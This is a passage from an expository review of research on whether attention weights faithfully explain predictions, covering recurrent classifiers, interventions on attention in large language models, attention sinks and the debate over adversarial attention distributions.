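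### Making hidden states less alike

Mohankumar and colleagues had a similar motivation, according to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), but they compared hidden states with each other instead of with the words. They had found that the states lay in a narrow cone, and they tried two ways of spreading them out.

Their Orthogonal LSTM changes the network itself. After computing a provisional state $\hat h_t$, it subtracts the part that points in the same direction as the sum of all earlier states, $\bar h_t$:

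$$h_t = \hat h_t - \frac{\hat h_t \cdot \bar h_t}{\bar h_t \cdot \bar h_t}\, \bar h_t$$

The Diversity LSTM is an ordinary LSTM trained with conicity, a measure of similarity, added to the loss. This lowered conicity on IMDB from 0.69 to 0.08, the value for random directions.

Mohankumar and colleagues then shuffled the attention weights. In several datasets this hardly changed the output of the ordinary LSTM, but it considerably changed the outputs of both new models. They also erased hidden states one at a time, starting with the state that had the largest weight, until the predicted class changed. The ordinary LSTM often kept its prediction until a large fraction had been erased, while the new models changed theirs much sooner. In paraphrase detection, even the new models changed their predictions late, perhaps because the task requires the whole sentence. In question answering, even the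 ordinary LSTM changed its answer quickly, because it attended to the answer word in the passage.

Both tests act on hidden states, not on words, so they can't show that a highlighted word mattered. Low conicity can't show this either, because conicity depends only on which vectors occur in a text, not on their positions. If an encoder stored the information about every word one position too late, its conicity would be the same, but every heat map would highlight the wrong word. Tying would penalise such an encoder.

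They also examined which words receive attention. For each model, they trained a separate network to select a small set of words that was enough for an accurate prediction. On IMDB, these words received 47% of the attention in the ordinary LSTM and 76% in the Diversity LSTM, even though its sets were shorter. In Yelp reviews, punctuation received 28.6% of the attention in the ordinary LSTM and 3.1% in the Diversity LSTM. Annotators who compared heat maps from the two models preferred the Diversity LSTM's for 72% of the Yelp reviews and 99% of the simplest bAbI questions, which is evidence of plausibility.

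The Diversity LSTM was usually almost as accurate as the ordinary LSTM, but on sentiment tasks it may have gained little from being recurrent. Its accuracy was 80.0% on SST and 88.5% on IMDB, while a model that processed each word separately reached 80.1% and 88.3%. Context clearly helped elsewhere, such as on the CNN questions, where the word-by-word model scored 37.4%, the Diversity LSTM 58.2% and the ordinary LSTM 63.1%.

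### Adversarial training on attention scores

Adversarial training sounds like a direct remedy for adversarial attention distributions, but it deals with a different kind of change. Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, perturb the attention scores in the direction that most increases the loss:

$$r = \varepsilon \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_{s}\, \mathcal{L}(s)$$

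Here $s$ is the vector of scores and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the perturbation. The network then trains on the sum of its ordinary loss and its loss with the scores $s + r$. This method looks for a limited change in the scores that makes the prediction worse, unlike Jain and Wallace's search for a large change in the weights that preserves the prediction.

The per-token logits $z_t$ show what the perturbation does in a two-class model. If $z$ is the logit for the whole text, differentiating the softmax gives

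$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_t} = \alpha_t (z_t - z)$$

The three-word text from the earlier example has per-token logits of −5, −1 and 1 and attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The derivatives are −1.08, 0.66 and 0.42, so the perturbation lowers the score of the first word and raises the scores of the other two. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the weights become 0.30, 0.55 and 0.15, and the probability of the positive class rises from 0.04 to 0.13.

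Training against such perturbations rewards a model for keeping its prediction when the scores change. The model can do this by making the gaps between scores so large that the perturbation barely affects the weights. It can also make the per-token logits alike, so that $z_t - z$ is close to zero and the weights have little effect on the prediction. This second method would make adversarial attention distributions easier to find. Jain and Wallace's original complaint was that large changes in the weights often had no effect on the prediction, yet Kitada and Iyatomi describe Jain and Wallace's models as vulnerable to perturbations of attention.

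Kitada and Iyatomi report heat maps that focus strongly on a few words, which fits the first of these possibilities. Attention also correlated more strongly with gradients. On SST, the average correlation rose from 0.652 to 0.852 with adversarial perturbations, and to 0.876 in a variant that builds the perturbation from differences between the scores, but fell to 0.531 with random perturbations. Random perturbations still produced most of the improvement in classification, raising F1 on SST from 79.3 to 81.9, compared with 82.2 for the better adversarial variant. Because they did not search for alternative weights or shuffle the trained ones, their results don't show whether the predictions came to depend more on attention.

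### Training the weights to beat random ones

Other researchers have made dependence on the weights part of the training objective. *Counterfactual Attention Learning for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization and Re-identification* (2021) keeps an image's feature maps fixed and replaces the learned attention with random, uniform or reversed attention. The training rewards the learned attention for improving on the prediction with the replacement. Rašajski et al. (2026), in *Causal Supervision of Attention for Affective Behaviour Analysis*, use the same idea to recognise emotions in faces. They draw random weights $\tilde a$, subtract the resulting prediction from the prediction with the learned weights $a$, and train the difference to match the correct label $y$:

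$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CSA}} = \mathcal{L}\big(\hat Y_{x,a} - \hat Y_{x,\tilde a},\; y\big)$$

A model trained in this way should do well on a shuffling test, because the training loss measures nearly the same thing. The adversarial search is harder to pass, because random weights only sample the alternatives, and the search may find one they missed that leaves the prediction unchanged.

### Supervised attention and removal tests

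Researchers can also train a model to attend to the words people consider evidence, then remove the highlighted words to see whether the prediction depended on them. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained one attention head in BERT to match the words that annotators had marked as reasons for a label. On English posts, a score for overlap with the annotators' words rose from 0.130 for ordinary BERT attention to 0.539. Removing the highlighted words reduced the model's confidence by 0.417, compared with 0.447 for ordinary BERT, so the attention weights became much more plausible but, by this measure, no more faithful.

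This result is unsurprising because the supervised head is one of BERT's 144, and the classifier reads the output of the last layer, four layers above that head. The model can therefore match the annotations with that head and use the others for its prediction. The removal score is also imperfect. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) warns that removing or masking words can produce inputs unlike any in the training data, so a drop in confidence may be partly due to the unusual input.

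In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) report better results for images. They use "attention" to mean a Grad-CAM heat map, computed from a network's internal features and the gradients of its output, rather than a set of softmax weights. Their training loss adds the average heat outside a mask that outlines the object and subtracts the average heat inside it. They tested six networks on breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers.

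To test faithfulness, they blacked out pixels from hottest to coldest and measured the area under the model's confidence curve, where a smaller area means confidence fell faster. They also started from a black image and restored the hottest pixels first. In that test, a larger area is better.

| CAMAL compared with | Area when removing pixels | Area when restoring pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Training guided by CLIP, an image-text model | 39% lower | 35.3% higher |
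| Ordinary training | 13.6% lower | 6.4% higher |

The CLIP-guided heat maps that Hundal and colleagues emphasise as a comparison were a weak baseline. For one network on the pet photographs, their overlap with the animal was 2.5%, compared with about 11% after ordinary training and 67% with CAMAL. The gain over ordinary training better measures what supervision adds, and it is much smaller than the gain in overlap.

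Even that gain may not come entirely from greater faithfulness. CAMAL trains the heat map to cover the whole object, and blacking out a whole cat would make almost any classifier less confident that the picture shows a cat. To help separate the two explanations, researchers could remove pixels in the order given by CAMAL's heat maps and test the ordinary model on the resulting images. If its confidence fell just as fast, the maps would mainly be showing where the object is.

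### Sensitive weights that highlight the wrong word

A model can depend heavily on its attention weights and still produce misleading heat maps. Suppose a BiLSTM reads a negative review of 179 tokens and gathers all the evidence in the hidden state at the final full stop. That state has a per-token logit of −6, every other state has 0, and the full stop gets 90% of the attention. The review's logit is then −5.4, which gives a probability of 0.004 that the review is positive.

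This model passes every test of sensitivity, but its heat map highlights a full stop, even though the review is negative because of words like "waste". Uniform weights raise the probability to 0.49, and nearly every random shuffle has a similar effect. Jain and Wallace's search, with its limit of 0.01, must leave at least 70% of the weight on the full stop. Erasing the state with the largest weight removes all the evidence.

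Trained networks can do much the same. Amini and Kosseim's BiLSTM adversary, for example, attended to "something" instead of the sentiment word. Bai and colleagues note that learned weights sometimes highlight commas, full stops and separator tokens. A highlighted full stop looks suspicious, but a highlighted sentiment word doesn't. If the encoder gathered evidence from an actor's name at the position of "boring", the heat map would highlight "boring" and give a convincing but wrong explanation of the prediction.

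The training methods differ in how well they discourage a model from gathering the evidence in one state. Diversity training does not prevent it, because the state that holds the evidence can point in a different direction from all the others. Training against random weights could even encourage it in a recurrent network, since random weights perform worst when one state holds all the evidence. Tying discourages it, but the penalty is an average over all positions. If the state at the full stop has a squared distance of 4 from its embedding and $\delta = 10$, it adds $10 \times 4 / 19 = 2.1$ to the loss for a 19-word sentence but only 0.22 for a 179-word review. A prediction of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 under the usual classification loss, so gathering the evidence in one state could still lower the total loss for the longer text.

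Tutek and Šnajder say that their changes are not sufficient, and that a single bad explanation could have consequences when people rely on it for a decision. A test can catch the full-stop model only if it changes the words and runs the encoder again. Deleting "waste" and the other negative words would change the prediction, but deleting the full stop might not, because the encoder could gather the same evidence at another position.

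## Changing attention in large language models

A recurrent classifier uses its attention weights once, just before the output layer. A language model has hundreds of attention heads over many layers, and each layer's output feeds the next. Changing one head's weights could affect the prediction less than in the classifier, because the head is one of many, or it could affect the prediction more, because the change alters the input to every later layer.

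### How a change reaches the output

A transformer language model keeps a vector for each token, and every layer adds to it. After $L$ layers, the vector is

$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \big(a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $h^{(0)}$ is the token's embedding, $a^{(l)}$ is the combined output of the attention heads in layer $l$, and $m^{(l)}$ is the output of a small network that processes each position separately. The model predicts the next token from $h^{(L)}$ at the last position. Each term can reach $h^{(L)}$ by addition alone, bypassing the attention in later layers. Researchers call this route the residual path.

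Changing the attention weights of a head in the fifth layer directly changes one term of the sum. But the sixth layer computes its queries, keys and values from the altered sum, so its attention weights change too, as do those of every later layer. The model's logits are also not an exact average of per-token logits weighted by an early layer's attention, as the logit was in Jain and Wallace's classifier, where the hidden states stayed fixed when the weights changed.

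The null-space proof still applies to large language models. If new attention weights leave a head's output unchanged, every later layer receives the same input, however deep the model is. But the new weights may be almost the same as the old ones, so experiments are needed to determine how much language models depend on their attention weights.

### Shifting attention towards function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed the attention weights in four models, each with at most 3.2 billion parameters. They were testing whether function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) relay context through a text, in which case giving them more attention should help a model use earlier words. They added a constant $\delta$ to the attention score of every function token before the softmax,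 in all heads and layers at once, and tried values of $\delta$ up to 2 on Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens.

With $\delta = 2$, the mean attention at function tokens five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. These are relative increases of 16% and 24%, not shares of all the attention. They are surprisingly small for such a bias. If function tokens hold a share $p$ of a head's attention, the bias multiplies each of their weights by

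$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{1 + p\,(e^{\delta} - 1)}$$

For $\delta = 2$ and $p = 0.3$ this is 2.5, an increase of about 150%. An increase of 16–24% would require function tokens to already have about 80% of the attention. The starting values are also almost the same as the mean attention to all tokens five positions back, which was 0.0113 in OPT and 0.0110 in LLaMA-1B. The measurement may therefore have included other tokens, which lose weight under the bias, so the real shift may have been larger.

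The table shows the largest effects at any distance, in percentage points.

| Model | Layers | Random seeds | Largest improvement | Largest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 10 | 0.33, not significant | none reported |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16 | 2 | none significant | none reported |
| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 5 | 2.82, at 15 tokens | 1.53, at 40 tokens |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 28 | 2 | none reported | 5.03, at 10 tokens |

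In OPT, gains at short distances and losses at long ones roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly reflects a model's behavior rather than causing it, and that function tokens contribute through their hidden states.

The experiment supports this conclusion only weakly, because it is unclear what the percentage points measure. Dangal and Shakya call them changes in "degradation", but the only formula they give for degradation is the drop in attention as tokens get further away. If they measured this drop, the experiment doesn't show what happened to the predictions. They also confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90. The OPT effects are uncertain too. If the test covered the same 19 distances as their first experiment, correcting for the number of comparisons would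 require a p-value below 0.0026, and the smallest they report is 0.003.

Their evidence about hidden states comes from inserting commas, roughly at clause boundaries. In GPT-2, this lowered the probability of a target word 80 tokens away by 0.007, whereas inserting random words at random places lowered it by 0.029. The two tests differed in where the insertions were made as well as in what was inserted. In LLaMA-3B, the commas improved the target's rank among the model's possible next words.

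In a further test, each text contained four invented facts, and the model had to rank the correct name above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT succeeded in 84% of trials, LLaMA-1B in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10%, where guessing would give 25%. Attention had dropped by 82% in OPT, 90% in LLaMA-1B and 92% in GPT-2, so the models that kept more attention on distant tokens retrieved more facts. Dangal and Shakya take the gap between OPT and LLaMA-1B as their best evidence that the drop in attention doesn't determine retrieval. Comparing three models of different sizes can't establish a cause, but it doesn't support their conclusion either. OPT's own results are better evidence for it, because its success rose from 36% at 10 tokens to 84% at 80 while its attention fell, although the spacing between the facts also changed with the distance.

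### Similar attention, different responses

Two models can have nearly the same attention map and still depend on different parts of a text. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models yes-or-no questions about short passages. They removed one sentence of the prompt at a time, 27,516 in all, and recorded how much the log-odds of the two answers changed. For five open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, they also recorded the attention to each sentence and the change in the final hidden state.

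The table gives the median $r^2$ over pairs of models, where $r^2$ is the share of the variation in one model's values that a linear function of the other's explains. The log-odds rows include the six models that Chlenski and colleagues used only through an interface that gave no access to their internals.

| What is compared | Removing sentences | Removing single words |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in both models | 0.904 | 0.801 |
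| Size of the change in the final hidden state | 0.843 | 0.538 |
| Direction of that change, relative to the answer | 0.201 | 0.019 |
| Change in the log-odds | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Attention in one model, change in the log-odds in another | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Among the five open models alone, the median for changes in the log-odds after removing sentences was 0.40. These models have matching attention but respond differently when part of the input is removed, unlike Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries, which had matching predictions but different attention. Finding the same heat map in several models is therefore poor evidence that they reached their answers in the same way, or that the map identifies the sentence a particular answer depended on.

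The value of 0.002 overstates how badly attention fails, because attention is never negative, whereas removing a sentence can push the answer towards either "yes" or "no". Suppose three sentences receive 40%, 40% and 20% of the attention, and removing them changes the log-odds by 2, −2 and 0. The two sentences that matter receive the most attention, but the correlation between attention and the changes is zero. Chlenski and colleagues did use the size of the effect when they tested the change in the hidden state as a predictor. That change explained 10.8% of the variation in the size of another model's response, and 42.5% for sentences from the passage alone. Comparing attention with the size of the effect would be a fairer test. This objection doesn't affect the contrast between 0.90 and 0.40, since both figures compare quantities of the same kind.

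The result also depends on how one combines hundreds of heads into one map. Chlenski and colleagues tried the mean, the maximum and attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers while allowing for the residual path. Rollout was almost unrelated to the other two, with an $r^2$ of at most 0.054. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) accounts for heads' different roles and learns to use their attention weights to predict the effect of removing tokens. A plain average may therefore discard information from individual heads.

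### Heads whose weights matter little

Some heads have little effect on the output whatever they attend to. In their review of experiments that remove heads, Kadem and Zheng report that the heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important. Some heads with easily interpreted patterns were dispensable, while some with less readable patterns were critical. They also describe backup heads that become active only when another head is missing, so a head whose removal changes little may still contribute when it is present.

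Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested 14 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On average, they could set the outputs of more than 12% of attention heads to zero, chosen separately for each input, and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. Measuring the length of each head's output vector was usually the best way to find such heads. Looking only for heavy attention to the first token missed some of them, equal to more than 7% of all heads.

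Some changes to an inactive head's attention weights would still affect its output. The output is small because the head attends to tokens with short value vectors, and moving that attention to tokens with long ones would make it large. Accuracy is also as coarse a measure as F1, and can miss changes in probability far larger than Jain and Wallace's search allowed.

In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 124 million parameters and, halfway through, replaced the attention weights in a quarter of its heads with fixed weights averaged over many texts. They then continued training. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, ended up 0.77% higher than with ordinary attention. For a model with a billion parameters, the increase was 0.51%. Adjusting those heads' weights to each text evidently did little to improve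 the models' predictions.

But Li and colleagues had picked the heads whose weights varied least between texts, so the fixed weights were probably close to the ones the heads would have computed. Picking heads at random nearly doubled the drop in performance in the smaller model. The drop was still small given that the fixed weights ignore the text, but the rest of the network had half of the training to adapt to them. The classifiers that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained with uniform weights could adapt in much the same way.

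In experiments on four datasets, *ART* (2026) found that masking even one head whose attention pattern was local significantly impaired a model's answers, whereas masking a few heads whose attention was uniform made little difference.

### Attention sinks

Attention heads in language models often put most of their weight on a token with little meaning, usually the first one in the text. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. Delimiters and words like "and" can also be sinks. A head with nothing useful to contribute can put its weight on a sink, as BERT's heads do with the separator token. This adds little to the head's output if the sink's value vector is short.

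*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) measured value vectors in five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families. The first token's value vector was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as an ordinary one in the same head. It also pointed slightly against the others, with a median cosine of about −0.1 to −0.2.

Moving attention weight from one sink to another changes a head's output much less than moving it from a sink to an ordinary word. Suppose ordinary value vectors have length 1, and the first token and a comma both have value vectors of length 0.1. A head puts 90% of its attention on the first token and none on the comma. Moving the 90% to the comma gives a JSD of 0.62 and changes the head's output by at most $0.9 \times (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.18$. Moving it to an ordinary word changes the output by at least $0.9 \times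 (1 - 0.1) = 0.81$, more than four times the length of the original output, which was at most 0.19.

Moving attention between the first token and the comma produces a very different distribution by JSD, but it would hardly change anyone's explanation of the prediction, because neither token looked like a reason for it. This is much weaker evidence against heat maps than moving the highlight from "waste" to "was". Some sinks are also harder to change without affecting the output. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output.

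Short value vectors can matter too. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured how much each token adds to an attention layer's output $o_i$ in the direction of that output:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\, \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\, \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

Here $\tilde v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the head's output matrix. The contributions sum to one over all heads and tokens, but a token that opposes the output has a negative contribution. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention weight explained only 7.9% of the variation in the first token's contribution, compared with 44.9% for other tokens. Even among tokens other than the sinks, removing those ranked highest by the size of their contribution increased perplexity more than removing those ranked highest by attention, in all four models tested.

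Cunningham and Cirone then shrank the first token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector got shorter, whereas it should have changed little if sinks only held unused attention. They suggest that the sink cancels the combined effect of many small weights on other tokens. Because the test changed nearly every layer at once, any single head's sink could still have a negligible effect. But the result suggests that many small changes, each harmless alone, could add up if someone altered the attention throughout a model.

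### The missing search

No published study appears to have run an optimised search for different attention weights that leave the output of a current language model or vision-language model unchanged. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) comes closest. It altered images so that a vision-language model's heat maps changed while its prediction stayed the same, but those maps show the similarity between image patches and text, not attention weights.

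The search would be much larger than Jain and Wallace's, which involves 179 weights for an average IMDB review. LLaMA-3.2-1B has 512 heads, and for a text of 512 tokens each head computes 131,328 weights, or about 67 million in total. Researchers could start with a single head and use the null space to find the weights furthest from the originals that leave its output exactly unchanged. Searching all the heads together would need a limit on the change in the next-token probabilities, since small errors in early layers can grow or cancel out in later ones.

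The search would also need a different measure of distance, because it could reach a high JSD just by moving attention from the first token to a comma. The measure could leave out attention sinks or count only the weight that moves between content words. The search would then show whether a language model can give the same answer with a heat map that suggests a different reason for it.

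## What the existence of alternative weights shows about faithfulness

The case against attention weights as explanations rests on a short argument, which Jain and Wallace give in pieces across their paper:

1. If attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, very different weights should give a different prediction.
2. For many texts, very different weights give almost the same prediction.
3. So for those texts, the attention weights do not faithfully explain the prediction.

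The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. The claim that such weights exist is fairly safe, because anyone can put them into the network and check the output. It is less certain that the weights are meaningfully different. JSD can be close to its maximum even when two heat maps highlight the same word at different positions, so the argument applies to fewer texts than the JSD scores suggest. It still applies when the heat maps highlight different words, such as "waste" and "was".

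Most of the dispute is about the claim that if attention weights are faithful, changing them should change the prediction. Suppose a course grade is 90% exam and 10% coursework, and a student scores 70 in both. The grade is 70, and it would still be 70 with the weights reversed. The original weights still correctly describe how the school calculated the grade. They would mislead only someone who took them to mean that the student got a 70 because of the exam.

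Attention weights always describe the calculation correctly, because the network multiplies each hidden state by its weight. People who show heat maps usually want to say more, for instance that the word "waste" caused the low score. Jain and Wallace mean this stronger claim when they write about words being responsible for an output. It matters for this claim whether the prediction would have been the same with the weight on other words.

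### One explanation among several

Jain and Wallace argue that the words "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that people use attention scores as an explanation, not the only one, and that a second explanation doesn't make the first false or meaningless.

The reply works well when any one of several words would have been enough for the prediction. Suppose a model's hidden states stay close to their words. In a five-word review, "boring" and "dull" each have a per-token logit of −5, and the other three words have 0. The model puts 90% of its attention on "boring" and 2.5% on each of the others, so the logit is −4.63 and the probability that the review is positive is 0.010. Moving all the attention to "dull" changes the probability to 0.007. The JSD between the two attention distributions is 0.63, so the search succeeds. Neither heat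 map is wrong, because the original just leaves out "dull", which would also have been enough.

When an input contains several plausible explanations for a prediction, Jain and Wallace would want the model to highlight all of them, but they accept that someone else might be satisfied with one that is sufficient. Which is better depends on the use. A hospital clerk who checks whether a discharge summary supports a diabetes code needs only one good passage. A patient who wants the code removed needs to know about every such passage, because correcting only the highlighted one may not change the prediction.

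Ordinary attention is not designed to list every sufficient word. Its weights sum to one, and training on labels does not reward the model for listing them all. The Shapley value is an established way to share credit among words. It averages a word's effect over all the combinations of other words that could be present. Bibal and colleagues' survey of the debate cites a 2021 result by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky that attention weights are not Shapley values.

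Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply is weaker for "waste" and "was", because the hidden state at "was" must have received its evidence from other words. If the two heat maps describe hidden states, they are compatible, like those for "boring" and "dull", because either state is enough for the prediction. If they describe words, the adversarial map is wrong. It also casts doubt on the original map, because it shows that a word can get high attention without being the source of the evidence. But the state at "waste" may still have got most of its evidence from "waste" itself, and the search for adversarial weights can't rule that out.

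Wiegreffe and Pinter also note that "explanation" has different senses. If an explanation only has to be convincing, the existence of other convincing explanations doesn't count against it, and the way to judge heat maps is to ask people, which Jain and Wallace did not do. That is true, but Jain and Wallace say explicitly that they mean faithful explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that it makes sense to require uniqueness in the stricter sense, where an explanation has to show how responsible each word was for the prediction, but they add that the model must be able to produce the alternative weights.

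### Weights the model would not have computed

Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that the trained model never computed the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace concede that the model's attention module might score them as unlikely. According to Bibal and colleagues, Ju and colleagues (2021) went further and argued that a network with manipulated weights is no longer a trained model, so manipulating them is meaningless.

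An experiment can show what a trained attention layer does even if it uses weights the model would be unlikely to produce. To find out whether a prediction depended on where the attention was, researchers have to put the attention somewhere else. Two ways to do this are setting a weight to exactly zero, which a softmax can't produce, and randomly shuffling the model's own weights, which gives a distribution the trained model would hardly ever compute. Ruling out unrealistic weights would leave almost no way to test the layer. Such weights are a problem only if the aim is to show that the model's own heat map could have looked different.

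It is also easy to build a model that computes a particular set of weights for one text. The additive scoring function is $s_t = v^\top u_t$, where $u_t = \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 Q)$. For a 19-word sentence, choosing the weights fixes the 19 scores up to a shared constant, which gives 19 linear equations for the entries of $v$. If $v$ has 128 entries and the vectors $u_t$ are linearly independent, these equations have a solution. Changing only $v$ can then produce any positive weights on that sentence and leaves the hidden states and output layer unchanged. The same $v$ would probably give useless weights on other sentences, so the condition is hard to meet only when one model has to meet it for many texts.

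Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversaries give nearly the same predictions as the base model for many texts while using different attention weights. But each adversary has its own hidden states, so its attention weights are not evidence that the base model's weights misrepresent the base model.

### Four separate questions

Much of the disagreement comes from treating four questions as one. The table matches each with the tests that address it.

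| Question | Tests | Result for recurrent classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the only set of weights that gives the output, with the hidden states fixed? | Per-input search | Often not, but positive diabetes cases usually allow only small changes |
| Could a trained model compute very different weights and make the same predictions? | Trained adversary | Yes for film reviews, less easily for hospital records |
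| Does changing the weights change the prediction? | Shuffling the weights, making them uniform, or erasing the largest | Little for many reviews and news texts, a lot for positive diabetes cases |
| Does a highlighted position stand for the word there? | Removing words and rerunning the encoder; comparison with a word-by-word encoder | Only loosely |

The guided classifier isn't in the table because it measures something else, namely whether the weights pick out informative words.

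A heat map of words is faithful only if the weights affect the prediction and the highlighted positions represent the words at those positions. Neither condition is enough alone, since a model can depend heavily on its weights and still highlight a full stop. The weights don't have to be the only ones that fit the output, as the course grade example shows, and it doesn't matter whether another model would have computed different weights.

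Adversarial weights are therefore direct evidence about uniqueness, which faithfulness doesn't require. They are also partial evidence about influence. If the new weights put almost nothing on the highlighted position and the prediction stays the same, the output layer could have reached that prediction without the highlighted state. But the search picks the replacement weights that best preserve the prediction. In the text with "boring" and "dull", it moves the attention from "boring" to "dull", the other negative word. Taking the attention off "boring" without choosing where it goes changes the prediction much more.

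### Erasing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith ran this kind of test when they erased the largest attention weight. They scaled up the remaining weights so that the averaged vector would not shrink to a size that the output layer had never received in training. If the erased state has weight $a$ and per-token logit $z_i$, and the whole text has logit $z$, the new logit is

$$z' = \frac{z - a z_i}{1 - a}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad z' - z = \frac{a}{1-a}\,(z - z_i)$$

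The effect of erasing a state depends on its weight and on how much its logit differs from that of the text. Erasing "boring" in the five-word text raises the logit from −4.63 to −1.25 and the probability from 0.01 to 0.22. If all five words had the same logit, erasing a state with 90% of the weight would not change the prediction. An erasure that keeps the prediction within the search's limit produces an adversarial distribution. Erasing a state with 90% of the weight gives a distribution with a JSD of 0.53 from the original.

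Serrano and Smith got their main results from hierarchical networks like those of Yang and colleagues, which attend first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. They erased only the sentence weights. The tasks were to sort questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and to predict ratings, in five or ten classes, for films, Amazon products and Yelp businesses.

Erasing the sentence with the largest weight changed the predicted class for about 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset. These rates are low for documents that averaged 4 to 16 sentences. For 84% to 90% of documents, neither erasing that sentence nor erasing a random other one changed the class. The weights still carried some information, since in 8% to 12% of documents erasing the top sentence changed the class while erasing the random one did not, and the reverse was much rarer.

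A change of class is a coarse measure, so Serrano and Smith also measured how much the output probabilities changed. Even when the top sentence had 0.4 more weight than the random one, erasing either one often had almost the same effect on the output. The formula for $z'$ gives one possible reason, similar to one that Serrano and Smith suggest. Erasing a sentence has little effect if the other sentences support the same prediction. For example, a question about sport may contain several sentences that each show its topic. A small effect from one erasure therefore doesn't prove that the model didn't use the sentence.

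To deal with this, they erased items one after another, in order of attention weight, until the predicted class changed. If attention ranks items by importance, this should take few erasures. They compared the attention ranking with a ranking by gradient, which measures how much a small increase in an item's weight would raise the probability of the predicted class. Sixteen of their models had encoders that mix information between words. In ten of these, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking for more than half of the documents. In all sixteen, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

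One reason is that the gradient depends on what each hidden state contains. It is large when the state on its own favours the predicted class over the others, which a heat map doesn't show. The comparison also somewhat favours gradients. A state with a large attention weight may oppose the predicted class, so erasing it early strengthens the prediction. The gradient ranking erases such states last. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that they defined importance relative to the predicted class, and that a state could also count as important for pushing towards another class.

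When they erased only a single item, the results were more mixed. In 14 of the 24 models, erasing the top item by gradient changed the predicted class less often than erasing the top item by attention. Ranking items by the product of weight and gradient did better than ranking by attention alone in all 24. So the weight helps predict an item's effect, but only together with the content of the hidden state.

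The results depended heavily on the encoder. Serrano and Smith also trained networks with one attention layer over all the words, often hundreds of them. With a recurrent encoder, they often had to erase a large share of the words before the predicted class changed. They had to erase far fewer with a convolutional encoder that mixed each word only with the two on either side, and fewer still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. This suggests that the recurrent encoder had spread the evidence over many positions, which weakens both the influence of any one weight and its connection to the word at its position.

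### Holding the hidden states fixed

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, reject this whole way of testing attention. They apply the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation, in which explaining an outcome by a cause means knowing how the outcome would have differed had the cause been different. This requires a surgical intervention, which changes the supposed cause while holding the other relevant causes fixed. They argue that nobody can intervene on attention this way, because the weights are only one part of a larger system that includes the earlier layers. They conclude that attention is by definition not a causal explanation, and that neither Jain and Wallace nor Serrano and Smith carried out a proper intervention.

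For the recurrent classifier, the objection seems mistaken. Grimsley and colleagues illustrate surgical intervention with a system of three variables, where A affects B and C, and B also affects C. The classifier has the same structure, since the hidden states affect the attention weights and both determine the context vector. Isolating the effect of the weights requires changing them while holding the hidden states fixed, as the per-input search does. The weights affect the output only through the context vector, so there is no other path to block.

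Researchers can read and set every variable in a neural network, which scientists can rarely do with other complex systems. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) treats a network's computation graph as a full causal graph from input to output. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* recommends isolating causal factors by systematically varying a model's components.

Such interventions also work in newer models. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) kept the total attention that a model gave to an image fixed and changed only how it was distributed over the image. The model's answers changed, but even ideal attention recovered only 49% to 60% of the answers that the model had gained from extra reasoning steps, so attention was one cause of the answers among others.

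Grimsley and colleagues also object that changing attention weights doesn't change the output smoothly. This is true of the predicted class, which jumps from one label to another, but the classifier's probability does change smoothly with the weights.

Part of their criticism is still valid, because keeping the hidden states fixed intervenes on only part of the model. It can show only what the weights do for those particular states, not how the words produced them. To find out whether "waste" made the score low, researchers have to change the word and run the encoder again. The two kinds of intervention can give different results, as they would for a model that gathers all its evidence in the hidden state for a full stop.

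Grimsley and colleagues are also right that an explanation isn't wrong just because it is unintuitive. This applies to the map that highlights "was" if we read it as a map of hidden states.

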